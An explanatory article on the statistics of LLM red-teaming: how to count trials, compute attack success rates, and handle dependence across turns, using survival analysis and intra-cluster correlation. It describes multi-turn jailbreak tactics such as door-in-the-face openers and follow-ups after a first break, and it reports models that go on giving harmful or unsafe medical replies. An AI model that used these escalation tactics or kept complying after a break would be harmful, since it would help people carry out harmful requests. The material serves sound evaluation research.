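# Counting Trials in LLM Red-Teaming: Conversations, Repeated Successes and Reproducible Records

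## What counts as a trial in red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, misbehaving might mean giving instructions for building a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". Some red-teamers type test messages into a chat window, while others use programs, often language models, to write and send thousands of them.

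Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a tester who simply asks will usually get a refusal. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The goal is the one harmful behaviour the tester is trying to elicit. It is usually written as a plain base request, such as a request for help setting up a phishing website, which steals passwords by imitating a real site. Many different jailbreaks can serve the same goal.

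A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether a reply counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, defines the judge as a function that takes a reply and its base request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public test of jailbreak resistance, reports that there is no standard definition of success. Some researchers require only that the model not openly refuse, others want a real attempt at an answer, and others want a reply that achieves the harmful purpose. The benchmark's own judge, a group of language models, gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it would help someone carry the act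 out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation, so a reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts. Nine human reviewers who rated 40 replies agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less well on the two scores (0.54 and 0.63).

A judge's mistakes directly affect the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "success" with one system and "failure" with the other.

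Red-teamers usually report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. The judge determines the number of successes, but the number of trials depends on what the tester counts as one trial. Testers can define a trial in several ways for a chatbot because of how chatbots handle conversations.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

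A model does not remember earlier messages in a chat, so it works from a transcript each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The request at the first turn holds one message, the request at the second holds three (the first message, the model's reply and the new message), and the request at the tenth holds nineteen, nine of them replies from the model. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) express this in *MT-JailBench* as rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁), where the model M produces the reply r at turn t from the new message q and the history H of all earlier messages and replies.

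Anthropic lets programmers insert replies into that history that Claude never wrote, and the model continues from them as it would from its own. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the history so that the programmer doesn't have to send it again. The model still has to process it. According to OpenAI's guide *conversation state*, a customer who chains replies this way pays for all the earlier input again at every turn.

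When a model gives a harmful reply at turn 2, that reply is part of the input at every later turn of the conversation. A new conversation starts with an empty history.

### Units that a tester can count

The smallest unit that can count as a trial is the reply, which is the unit Maple and colleagues use. They sent 264 base requests to eight models, first unchanged and then rewritten as jailbreaks, and defined the ASR as the number of violating replies divided by the number of replies evaluated. Over all the models and attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. This is the right kind of figure for measuring how often a single reply goes wrong. Each prompt in this benchmark was sent alone, with no history or follow-up, so counting replies, turns or conversations would give the same result.

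When a conversation has more than one turn, testers have to choose whether to count replies, turns or conversations as trials. A single turn can contain several replies if the tester regenerates an answer. Counting turns is useful for measuring how much of an exchange was harmful, while counting conversations shows how often an exchange goes wrong at all. In the second case, a conversation is a success if it contains a break, meaning a first successful reply, and a failure otherwise.

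The success rate can be much lower when turns are counted instead of conversations. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how adversarial conversations develop, draws on 7,525 conversations, each limited to eight turns, and reports that 69.6% succeeded. Every failed conversation used all eight turns, while the successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. That works out at about 4.7 turns per conversation, so if each success contributes one harmful turn, only about 15% of the turns succeeded. A tester can fix the number of conversations in advance, but the number of turns here depended partly on the results, because each failed conversation added eight turns to the denominator and an early success added only two or three.

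In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a whole conversation as one attempt and judge it only by its last reply. They use a separate symbol for the looser measure, which counts an attempt as successful if any of the first ten turns succeeds.

Testers seldom stop after one conversation, though. They usually run a campaign, a series of attempts in which earlier results guide the next one. The automated attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare all work this way. After each reply, the program may continue, reword its last message, return to an earlier point or give up. When the researchers held all the attacks to the same limits on turns, retries and strategies, some methods lost much of their lead, which showed that the ASR had partly reflected how much searching each attacker was allowed to do. The campaign is the right unit for measuring whether a tester with a given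 budget will succeed, but the result means little unless the budget is reported too.

Finally, one can count each goal as a trial. Zhang and colleagues report ASR this way, as the percentage of 159 harmful behaviours for which the model gave a reply that the judge counted as a success. This measures how much of a list of harms a tester can reach, but not how often a given try works, since one goal may have taken a single conversation and another fifty.

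Red-teaming studies calculate attack success rates (ASRs) in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that ASRs generally reflect the fraction of goals met, and that the name is misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks. But Maple and colleagues count replies, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red-teaming with invented personas, divides successful attacks by attempted attacks and also reports the share of iterations with at least one success. These differences support the complaint that the name is misleading. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the ASR were frequently ambiguous and that published code often left out the calculation, so readers may be unable to tell which fraction a study reports.

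### One log, four percentages

After choosing a unit, a tester still has to ask whether its instances are independent. Two trials are independent if learning the result of one gives no reason to change the odds on the other. Coin tosses are the standard example. After nine heads in a row, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is unchanged, because earlier tosses don't affect later ones. This is true even of a biased coin that lands heads 5% of the time. Turns in a conversation are not independent, because the earlier turns are part of the model's input when it produces the next one.

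Suppose a tester opens 20 fresh conversations with a model and runs each for ten turns, 200 turns in all. In one conversation, the model refuses at turn 1, breaks at turn 2 and complies at every later turn. The model never breaks in the other 19. The tester saves a screenshot of each harmful reply and ends up with nine, one from the break and eight from continuations, which are further turns in a conversation that has already produced a success.

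How often did the attack succeed? The same log supports four answers.

| Fraction | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 10 | harmful turns by all turns, in the saved conversation only | 90% |
| 9 / 20 | captures by conversations | 45% |
| 9 / 200 | harmful turns by all turns | 4.5% |
| 1 / 20 | conversations that broke by all conversations | 5% |

The 45% is a mistake because it divides a count of replies by a count of conversations, so it can exceed 100%. If three conversations had broken at turn 2 instead of one, the tester would have had 27 captures from 20 conversations, a "success rate" of 135%.

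The 90% figure at least counts turns in both the numerator and the denominator. It correctly describes one conversation, which the tester selected because the attack succeeded. Reading it as the chance that the model will comply leaves out 190 turns in which the model did nothing wrong.

The 4.5% is a coherent measure of the share of all turns that were harmful, since the units match and nothing is missing. It is a poor guide to how easily the model breaks, because it depends on how long the tester continues the conversation after the break. If the tester had closed the broken conversation straight after turn 2, the log would show one harmful turn in 192, or about 0.5%. If the tester had continued it to turn 100, with the model complying throughout, the log would show 99 in 290, or 34%, even though the model would still have broken only once.

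The 200 turns are also not independent of one another, as coin tosses would be. If nine harmful replies fell at random among them, there would be roughly 1.2 quadrillion possible arrangements, and only 200 of these would put all nine in the same conversation (20 conversations, with ten choices for the turn that stays harmless). The probability of the pattern in the log would be about one in six trillion. The obvious explanation is that the later successes depended in some way on the first.

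The remaining figure, 5%, is the share of conversations that broke, one in twenty. Both numbers in the fraction count conversations, including those in which nothing happened, and the result doesn't depend on how long the tester continues after the break. It is the figure to report when the question is how often a fresh ten-turn conversation with this model breaks, although the margin of error is wide with only 20 conversations. The statement has to include "ten-turn" because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to break. The 5% and 4.5% are close only by coincidence. If the break had come at turn 9 instead of turn 2, the share of harmful turns would have fallen to 1%, while the share of broken conversations would still have been 5%. And if all 20 conversations had pursued a single goal, a tester who counts goals could report success on one goal out of one.

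### Showing that a failure can happen, and estimating how often it does

The nine captures still have value. In their closing discussion, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two uses of red-teaming. Often it serves as a kind of "existence proof", turning up examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, without trying to quantify them. Their objections to success rates apply only to the other use, in which red-teamers produce rates that someone might compare to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack works better.

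One success is enough for an existence proof. If a developer maintains that its model never gives out a certain kind of instruction, a single genuine capture refutes the claim, whether the tester got it on the first try or the thousandth. The other eight captures in the example may still be useful, because they show that the model did not recover once it had broken, and a later reply may be more detailed, and so more dangerous, than the first. But they are not evidence that the model breaks more often. Nor would 20 conversations without a break have proved that the model cannot break.

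Estimating how often a model breaks requires more than recording that it broke. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with an example from medicine. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new treatment, we can infer that other people would have the same chance of survival only if the patients represent them properly. Similarly, if one of 20 conversations broke the model, saying that it breaks in 5% of such conversations is a claim about conversations that nobody has held yet. To support that claim, a tester has to specify which conversations it covers, including their goals, conditions and standard of success, and count all the trials, including those that failed.

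In medicine, comparing the two-year survival rate under one treatment with the three-year rate under another doesn't show which treatment is better. Similarly, red-teamers can't tell which of two attacks is better by comparing the share of goals one reaches in many tries with the share the other reaches in a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues found such comparisons in well-cited papers. Usually nobody can correct them afterwards unless the original testers logged their data in fine detail. In the example, a tester who kept only the conversation in which the model failed could still prove the failure to the developer, but no one could calculate the 5% failure rate from that file because it omits the other 19 conversations.

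## How earlier turns change later ones in the same conversation

A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to how likely it is to follow all the text so far. In a chat, that text includes the model's own earlier replies, so they influence the next one just as the tester's messages do. The model may be continuing a transcript in which the assistant has refused every time, or one in which it has just given a harmful answer.

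Comparing two probabilities shows how much earlier turns matter in a set of conversations. P(success at turn t+1) is the chance of success at that turn over all conversations. P(success at turn t+1 | success at turn t), where the bar means "given", is the chance among only those conversations that succeeded at the previous turn. If turns were independent, the two would be equal. They differ widely in the earlier example of 20 conversations, one of which succeeded at turn 2 and at every later turn. Excluding each conversation's opening turn leaves 180 turns, of which 9 succeeded, or 5%. Eight of the 180 came immediately after a success, and all eight succeeded. The other 172 came after a failure, and only one of them succeeded, or 0.6%.

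Real conversations show a milder version of this. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, ran 500 scripted medical conversations on each of eight models. In each script, a user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks about medication over three turns. A reply counted as unsafe if it helped the plan along, for instance by recommending a drug or a dose. At turn 2, 63.0% of the 4,000 replies were unsafe. Among the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 53.7% of second replies were unsafe. By subtraction, 956 of the second replies in the other 1,085 conversations were unsafe, or 88.1%, which is 34 percentage points higher than after a safe first reply.

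This gap could appear even if the first reply had no effect on the second, because the figures pool eight models and 500 scenarios. A model that freely gives medication advice at turn 1 would probably do so at turn 2 without the earlier history. Suppose that half of a tester's goals are easy, with a 90% chance of success at every turn, half are hard, with a 10% chance, and earlier turns have no effect on later ones. The overall success rate at turn 2 is 50%. But a success at turn 1 suggests that the goal is easy, so the rate at turn 2 among conversations that succeeded at turn 1 is 82%. The cause makes little difference for counting trials, because the first success partly predicts the second either way. But it does affect whether the problem extends across conversations, since easy goals also make outcomes in separate conversations correlated, while history affects only its own conversation.

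The tester can add to the dependence by writing each message in response to the last reply. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), another study of medical conversations, compares several ways of continuing a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini. Around 35% of first replies were unsafe under every method. At turn 2, the unsafe share was 50.9% with follow-up messages from a fixed template and 77.7% with a live adversary. Some of that difference may reflect better-written messages, but the rise under the fixed template can't come from a tester who adapts. Jamil and Schmitt also ruled out adaptation, by fixing every user message before they collected any replies.

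Earlier turns can also affect a judge's verdicts on later ones. Jamil and Schmitt's automated judge received the conversation up to each reply, because a sentence such as "yes, twice a day" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what came before. But after a harmful answer, a judge may be more likely to label the next one harmful too. Showing the judge only the latest exchange avoids this, but the judge may then miss harm that depends on the context.

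### The same request after different openings

To measure the effect of earlier turns, a researcher has to keep the request fixed and change what comes before it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, did this with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The title refers to a persuasion technique in which someone asks for a large favour, is refused, and then asks for the smaller favour they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

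Jordan used 60 questions that models often refuse but that aren't dangerous. Each asks for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the worst in some respect. Jordan asked each question in a new conversation, either as the first message or after one of three openers: a harmless factual question on the same topic, a more extreme version of the same request, or an extreme request on an unrelated topic. The model's reply to the opener stayed in the conversation history. Jordan ran each question ten times per model in each of these four conditions, so every percentage below is based on 600 conversations. Two judge models from other companies received only the final question and its reply, and a reply counted as compliant only if both classified it that way.

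| Model | Asked first | After a harmless question | After a larger version of the request | After an unrelated large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
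| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Jordan remeasured the "asked first" rates and got results within about two points of these.

The final question is identical in every column, so the large differences within a row are effects of the opening turn. After the larger request, Opus 5 complied more than twice as often as when it was asked the question with no earlier turn (a gain of 36.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 28.2 to 45.0). Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at nearly the same rate as Opus 5 with no earlier turn, but almost stopped complying after the larger request. The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, although the drop could be chance on two that rarely complied anyway. A tester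 who opened with these questions would report a success rate of about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 1% if they were the second message of a friendly chat.

Dependence can therefore lower a success rate as well as raise it. Jordan cites a multilingual red-teaming study by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. Like the figures from Jamil and Schmitt, this is a correlation, and models that refuse often, or hard goals, could account for much of it. Still, a tester shouldn't count ten refusals or nine harmful replies in one conversation as independent evidence of how safe the model is.

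The average for Opus 5 combines trials with very different results, depending on how the model handled the opening request. In 57.5% of the trials it clearly refused the larger request, and it then complied with the smaller one 42.3% of the time. In the rest, where the first reply often gave away much of what the larger request asked for, it complied 97% to 98% of the time. Part of this gap must be selection, since the model was likely readier to answer the questions on which it made early concessions. But those concessions don't explain all of the gain from opening with a larger request. When Jordan kept only the trials with a refused opening request and compared them with the same questions asked without one, compliance was still 33.7 points higher.

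Jordan tentatively suggests that a model tends to stick to the position it took in its previous reply, so the effect of a refusal depends on what the model objected to. For example, a model that refused to present a ranking of every company as objective fact can still offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but if it refused to write some piece of code, the same objection applies to a shorter version. This explanation is based only on the models' behaviour, and it can't explain why answering a harmless question should make the next refusal more likely.

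The results also depend on the kind of request. Jordan repeated the comparison on six models, using requests from public test sets that the models sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. On these requests, the harmless opening made little difference, and no model gained significantly from the larger request. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions, fell by 13.3 points, though with only 30 requests the true change could be zero. Because the effect changes direction with the model and the request, a tester can't correct for it by multiplying the success rate by a fixed factor.

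### After a first success

Jordan studied how refusals and harmless exchanges affect the next turn. A red-teamer with nine captures from one conversation has more need to know how a success affects it. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used four automated attacks to try to get 15 models to answer 320 harmful requests from a public test set. Whenever an attack worked, they asked 11 general follow-up questions about the answer, each as a second turn after the same first exchange. Claude 3 Sonnet rated each second reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a success.

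The follow-ups succeeded 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the attack. (The paper's discussion gives a range of about 30% to 40%, which doesn't match its results table.) Rates varied widely between models. For the attack with the highest average, the rate was 10% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 93% for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. These models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of how persistence works than of how current systems behave.

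The experiment lacks the comparison that Jordan's provides, and one would hardly be possible for relevant follow-ups. A question such as "what does the second step require?" makes no sense as an opening message, so it has no success rate in that position to compare with the 53% to 65%. Follow-ups were also sent only for requests on which the model had already complied. The result therefore measures persistence, the chance that a model that has complied once in a conversation will do so again. It doesn't show how much of that persistence comes from the harmful text in the history and how much from the weakness that let the first attack succeed.

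Yang and colleagues also tried follow-ups on unrelated harmful topics, which they asked whether or not the first attack had worked. These succeeded less often, in 20% to 29% of cases on average. For 9% to 12% of the questions, the plain version worked as a second turn although an attack on the same question had failed as a first turn. The researchers call this gain a "free lunch". But they drew ten unrelated follow-ups for each of the 320 first-turn requests, so a typical question got about ten tries as a second turn, and some of the gain must come from the extra tries.

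They then used one of the attacks on two versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and extended some conversations to five turns. On the 7-billion-parameter version, an unrelated second question succeeded 3.75% of the time. Once a second question had worked, though, the success rates at turns 3, 4 and 5 were 78%, 80% and 67%. A tester who knew only the 3.75% rate and assumed the turns were independent would have expected about the same rate at turn 3. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 3.19% at turn 2 to about 80% at each of the next three turns.

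### Longer conversations

A determined user can easily continue past five turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer conversations and continued them after the first unsafe reply. They tested three open models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and the other about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

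The researchers measured conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. That range fell to 38–61% by depth 11 and 15–44% by depth 101. The share of safe replies declined in all six combinations of model and request.

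These percentages show how common unsafe replies are at each depth, but not how many conversations contain one. If half of the replies at every depth are unsafe, half of the conversations may have turned unsafe early and stayed that way while the other half stayed safe. Or every conversation may switch back and forth between safe and unsafe replies. The difference matters to a tester because half of the conversations are safe from start to finish in the first case and none are in the second. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations report the time to the first unsafe reply and the recovery after partial compliance.

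They also don't blame the length of the conversation alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier concessions all grow together, and the experiment doesn't separate them. One observation suggests that the history matters. In the later part of the conversations, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have improved. But the authors point out that a message can pursue a harmful aim in innocent words, so the classifier may have missed some of the pressure.

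The experiment also shows how quickly dependent results multiply. For the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every message, so each opening request grew into a tree with 2,048 complete paths. Two neighbouring paths are identical up to their last message. Each tree has only two first replies, so with ten trees per model and request, each first-turn safety rate is based on 20 replies. The thousands of replies at depth 11 all follow from those 20 and are affected by their content. Statisticians measure this similarity within groups as an intra-cluster correlation.

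*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the first reply predicts the whole conversation, using 14 models and users who meant no harm. Each conversation opened with a request that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, and had 4 to 12 messages, half of them the model's replies. In some conversations the user explained the purpose, and in others the user only pushed back, repeated the request or said something like "I see". A judge scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and each conversation received the highest score among its replies.

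Two of their results seem to conflict. When they grouped conversations by how helpful the first reply was, those that began with an outright refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer, with harmfulness scores of 3.0 to 3.3 where the user explained the purpose. The authors conclude that a firm refusal at turn 1 gives no lasting safety advantage. But in a regression that controlled for the model, the length of the conversation and the number of explanations, each extra point of harmfulness at turn 1 was associated with 0.56 extra points for the whole conversation.

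One reason for the mismatch is that the groups reflect how helpful the first reply was, while the regression uses how harmful it was. Another is that the highest score in a conversation includes the first turn's score, so if the first turn scores 4, the highest score can't be below 4. This would produce a correlation even if the turns were unrelated. Similarly, the higher of two independent dice rolls is always 6 when the first roll is a 6, but averages only 3.5 when the first roll is a 1. A cleaner test would compare the first reply's score with the highest score among the later replies.

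The same scoring exaggerates the difference between single replies and whole conversations. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, 9.4% of first replies reached the harmful range (4 or more), against 65.0% of conversations in which the user explained the purpose. Some of that rise comes from giving the model two to six chances instead of one. Conversations without explanations are a better baseline because they ran to the same lengths. In those, average harmfulness rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points from the first turn, depending on the model, and with explanations it rose by 0.6 to 2.4. The explanations therefore had an effect beyond that of the extra turns.

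### Using the later turns without counting them as trials

Turns after the first success still provide information about danger, because real attackers don't stop there. Someone who has talked a model into explaining the first stage of a crime will ask about the second, and a tester who ends the chat at the first success never finds out whether the model would have answered. Counting these later turns as additional trials is a mistake, but testers can avoid it by reporting them with separate measures.

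The most basic one records the turn at which each conversation first breaks. A tester can then calculate the hazard, which is the chance that a conversation breaks at a given turn if it hasn't broken before. If nₜ conversations are still unbroken when turn t begins and dₜ of them break at that turn, the hazard is dₜ / nₜ. A conversation leaves the count once it has broken, so continuing it can't affect the result. In the example, the hazard is 0 out of 20 at turn 1, 1 out of 20 at turn 2 and 0 out of 19 at every later turn.

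In Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, 53.1% of the replies at turn 3 were unsafe, but almost nine in ten of those came from conversations that had already produced an unsafe reply. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe at turn 2, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 did so at turn 3. The hazard at turn 3, meaning the share of conversations still safe after turn 2 that then turned unsafe, was therefore 16.6%. *PsychJail* (2026) contains a more extreme case. In its successful conversations, the jailbreak came at turn 1.2 to 1.4 on average, so statistics over whole five-turn conversations mostly describe what happens after the jailbreak.

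Multiplying the chances of surviving each turn gives the share of conversations that remain unbroken after turn t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to conversations of up to ten turns, treating the first unsafe reply as the equivalent of death. A conversation that reaches the limit without an unsafe reply is "censored", meaning that any unsafe reply would come after the observed turns.

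The estimator is most useful when conversations have different lengths. Suppose that one of 20 conversations breaks at turn 2, the tester abandons nine others after turn 4, and one of the remaining ten breaks at turn 6. The estimator gives 1 − (19/20 × 9/10), or 14.5%. Dividing two breaks by 20 conversations gives only 10%, because it counts the abandoned conversations as having survived turn 6. The estimator assumes that the abandoned conversations would have broken at the same rate as those that continued. If the tester abandoned the nine that looked least likely to break, 14.5% is too high. Fixing the number of turns in advance avoids this problem.

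In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, but they count attack strategies tried instead of turns. They also reduce the curve to one number by adding up the share of cases broken so far at each step. Applied to turns, this sum can distinguish models with the same final success rate. If 60% of conversations with one model break at turn 1 and 60% with another break only at turn 10, both have a ten-turn success rate of 60%, but the sums are 6.0 and 0.6.

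*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small experiment that uses the first-break measure and shows how easy it is to misread. An attacking model held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three target models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). A panel of three judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, and each conversation ended once the panel declared a success. The attack succeeded in four conversations, three in round 1 and one in round 2. Owiredu-Ashley reports a success rate of 26.7% and an average first break at round 1.25.

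The 1.25 is correct for the four conversations that broke, but it leaves out the 11 that lasted all ten rounds without breaking. A reader could easily take it to mean that these models usually break after about one round. Owiredu-Ashley also reports the average number of rounds completed, 7.67, which counts each unbroken conversation as ten rounds. The hazards, meaning the share of remaining conversations that broke in each round, show the pattern more fully: 3 out of 15 in round 1, 1 out of 12 in round 2, and 0 out of 11 in every round after that. None of these figures is precise, because each combination was tested in only one conversation. The attacking model also refused to write a message in three rounds, all against Gemini, so Gemini faced slightly less pressure than the other models.

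In conversations where no attack succeeded, the scores moved towards firm refusal by the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have detected the persistent harmful intent and become more resistant. That would fit with refusals making further refusals more likely, but the design allows other explanations. For example, the later attacks may have been weaker, because the attacking model had tended to drift from its goal in longer trial runs.

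A falling hazard, the share of unbroken conversations that break at each turn, is also weak evidence that models harden. Suppose that 50 of 100 conversations have a 50% chance of breaking at each turn and the other 50 can never break. On average, 25 of the 100 break at turn 1, about 12 of the remaining 75 at turn 2, and about 6 of the remaining 62 at turn 3. The hazard falls from 25% to about 17% and then 10% because the breakable conversations drop out, even though no conversation has become harder to break. This also helps explain how Owiredu-Ashley could see refusals harden while Salmani and Lewis saw safety decline. The late rounds in Owiredu-Ashley's experiment contain only conversations that had resisted so far, while those in Salmani and Lewis's experiment also contain the conversations that had already given way.

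One measure of persistence after a break is the share of broken conversations that still produce harmful replies one, two or five turns later. Recovery can be measured as the share that return to safe replies. Jamil and Schmitt found an unsafe reply at turn 2 in 2,521 conversations, of which 495 (about 20%) returned to a safe reply at turn 3. Recovery doesn't undo the harm, since the user already has the advice, but it makes the model less useful to someone who needs help with a long harmful task. The denominator for both measures is the number of conversations that broke, so the example's eight harmful continuations out of eight count as one case, because they all come from the same conversation. To estimate how often this model recovers, a tester would need more broken conversations rather than more turns in this one.

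Finally, a tester can measure how severe the outcome was. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the follow-up replies that counted as successes averaged about 4 out of 5 for harm. Talokar and colleagues also check how much of a harmful task the agent completed, for instance whether it used the right tools in the right order. No single reply contains the whole harm in such tasks, so the later turns are essential and the score describes the whole conversation.

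Adding up the severity of every reply would bring the double counting back, because a model can repeat the same information. Zheng and colleagues avoid this when they measure helpfulness. They list the pieces of information a user needs, about 18 per request, and credit each piece once per conversation. In the conversations with explanations, 77% of the listed information in a typical sixth reply had appeared earlier. A red-teamer could treat harmful information the same way and record what each of the nine captures adds to the ones before it. If the second supplies a missing step and the other seven only reword the first two, the red-teamer has one break, eight continuations and two replies' worth of harmful content.

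## What correlated results do to a success rate and its error margin

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gave a name to the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent results. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds under one metre and ten metres of lake water. The researcher leaves eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and collects them after a month. A statistical test may find a clear difference, but only between those two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and the researcher can't rule that out after testing only one spot at each depth.

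Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies in ecology and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. The fault lies in the combination of design and analysis. Eight bags at one spot measure the rate at that spot well, but the differences among them can't be used to calculate an error margin for the whole depth. Similarly, a red-teamer can learn a lot about one conversation from nine captures, but the captures become pseudoreplicates when they are counted as nine separate pieces of evidence about how often the attack works.

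### Two error margins from one log

The example log had nine harmful turns out of 200 (4.5%), all in one of its 20 conversations (5%). The two rates are close, but their error margins are very different.

Researchers usually express the margin as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if the experiment were repeated many times. The interval runs from about 2% to 8% for nine successes in 200 independent trials, and from about 0.1% to 25% for one success in 20. Both are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, calculated from the probability of each possible number of successes. A developer who wanted the rate below 10% would accept the model on the first interval and ask for more testing on the second.

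The first interval is too narrow because it treats the 200 turns as independent. The more similar the turns within a conversation are, the wider the interval should be.

### Intra-cluster correlation and effective sample size

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. Here each conversation is a cluster of ten turns. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how alike the results in a cluster are. For results that are either successes or failures, it is

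ρ = (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall success rate and P(both succeed) is the chance that two different results from the same cluster are both successes. If the results are independent, that chance is p², so ρ is 0. If the results in a cluster always match, the chance is p, so ρ is 1.

If the turns in the log were independent, two of them would both be harmful about 0.2% of the time (0.045²). But if we pick a conversation at random and then two of its turns, both are harmful 4% of the time, because we pick the broken conversation one time in 20 and two of its turns are both harmful 80% of the time. This makes ρ about 0.88.

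The usual estimate comes from analysis of variance, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them:

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Here m is the number of results per cluster, W is the average variance within a cluster, and B is m times the variance of the cluster averages. The averages in the log are 0.9 for one conversation and 0 for the other 19, so B is 0.405. Results vary only within the broken conversation, so W is 0.005. The estimate is 0.400 / 0.450, or about 0.89, which is slightly higher than 0.88 because it treats the 20 conversations as a sample.

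The effect on the error margin follows from adding up variances. Suppose that each of m results has variance σ². The variance of their sum contains m of these variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent results. The factor in square brackets, the design effect, is how many times larger the variance becomes because of clustering. Dividing the total number of results, n, by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise estimate.

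The design effect in the log is 1 + 9 × 0.89, or about 9, so the 200 turns give about as much information as 22 independent ones. That is close to the number of conversations, 20. The effective number would be exactly 20 if the broken conversation had been harmful at every turn, including the first.

Lengthening a conversation adds little information about the success rate. A cluster of m results from one conversation carries as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent results, which equals 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero, so this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

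| Turns in the conversation | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

If the tester had continued all 20 conversations to turn 100, and ρ had stayed at 0.89, the extra 1,800 turns would have raised the effective sample size from 22.2 to 22.5. Holding 20 more ten-turn conversations instead would have doubled it.

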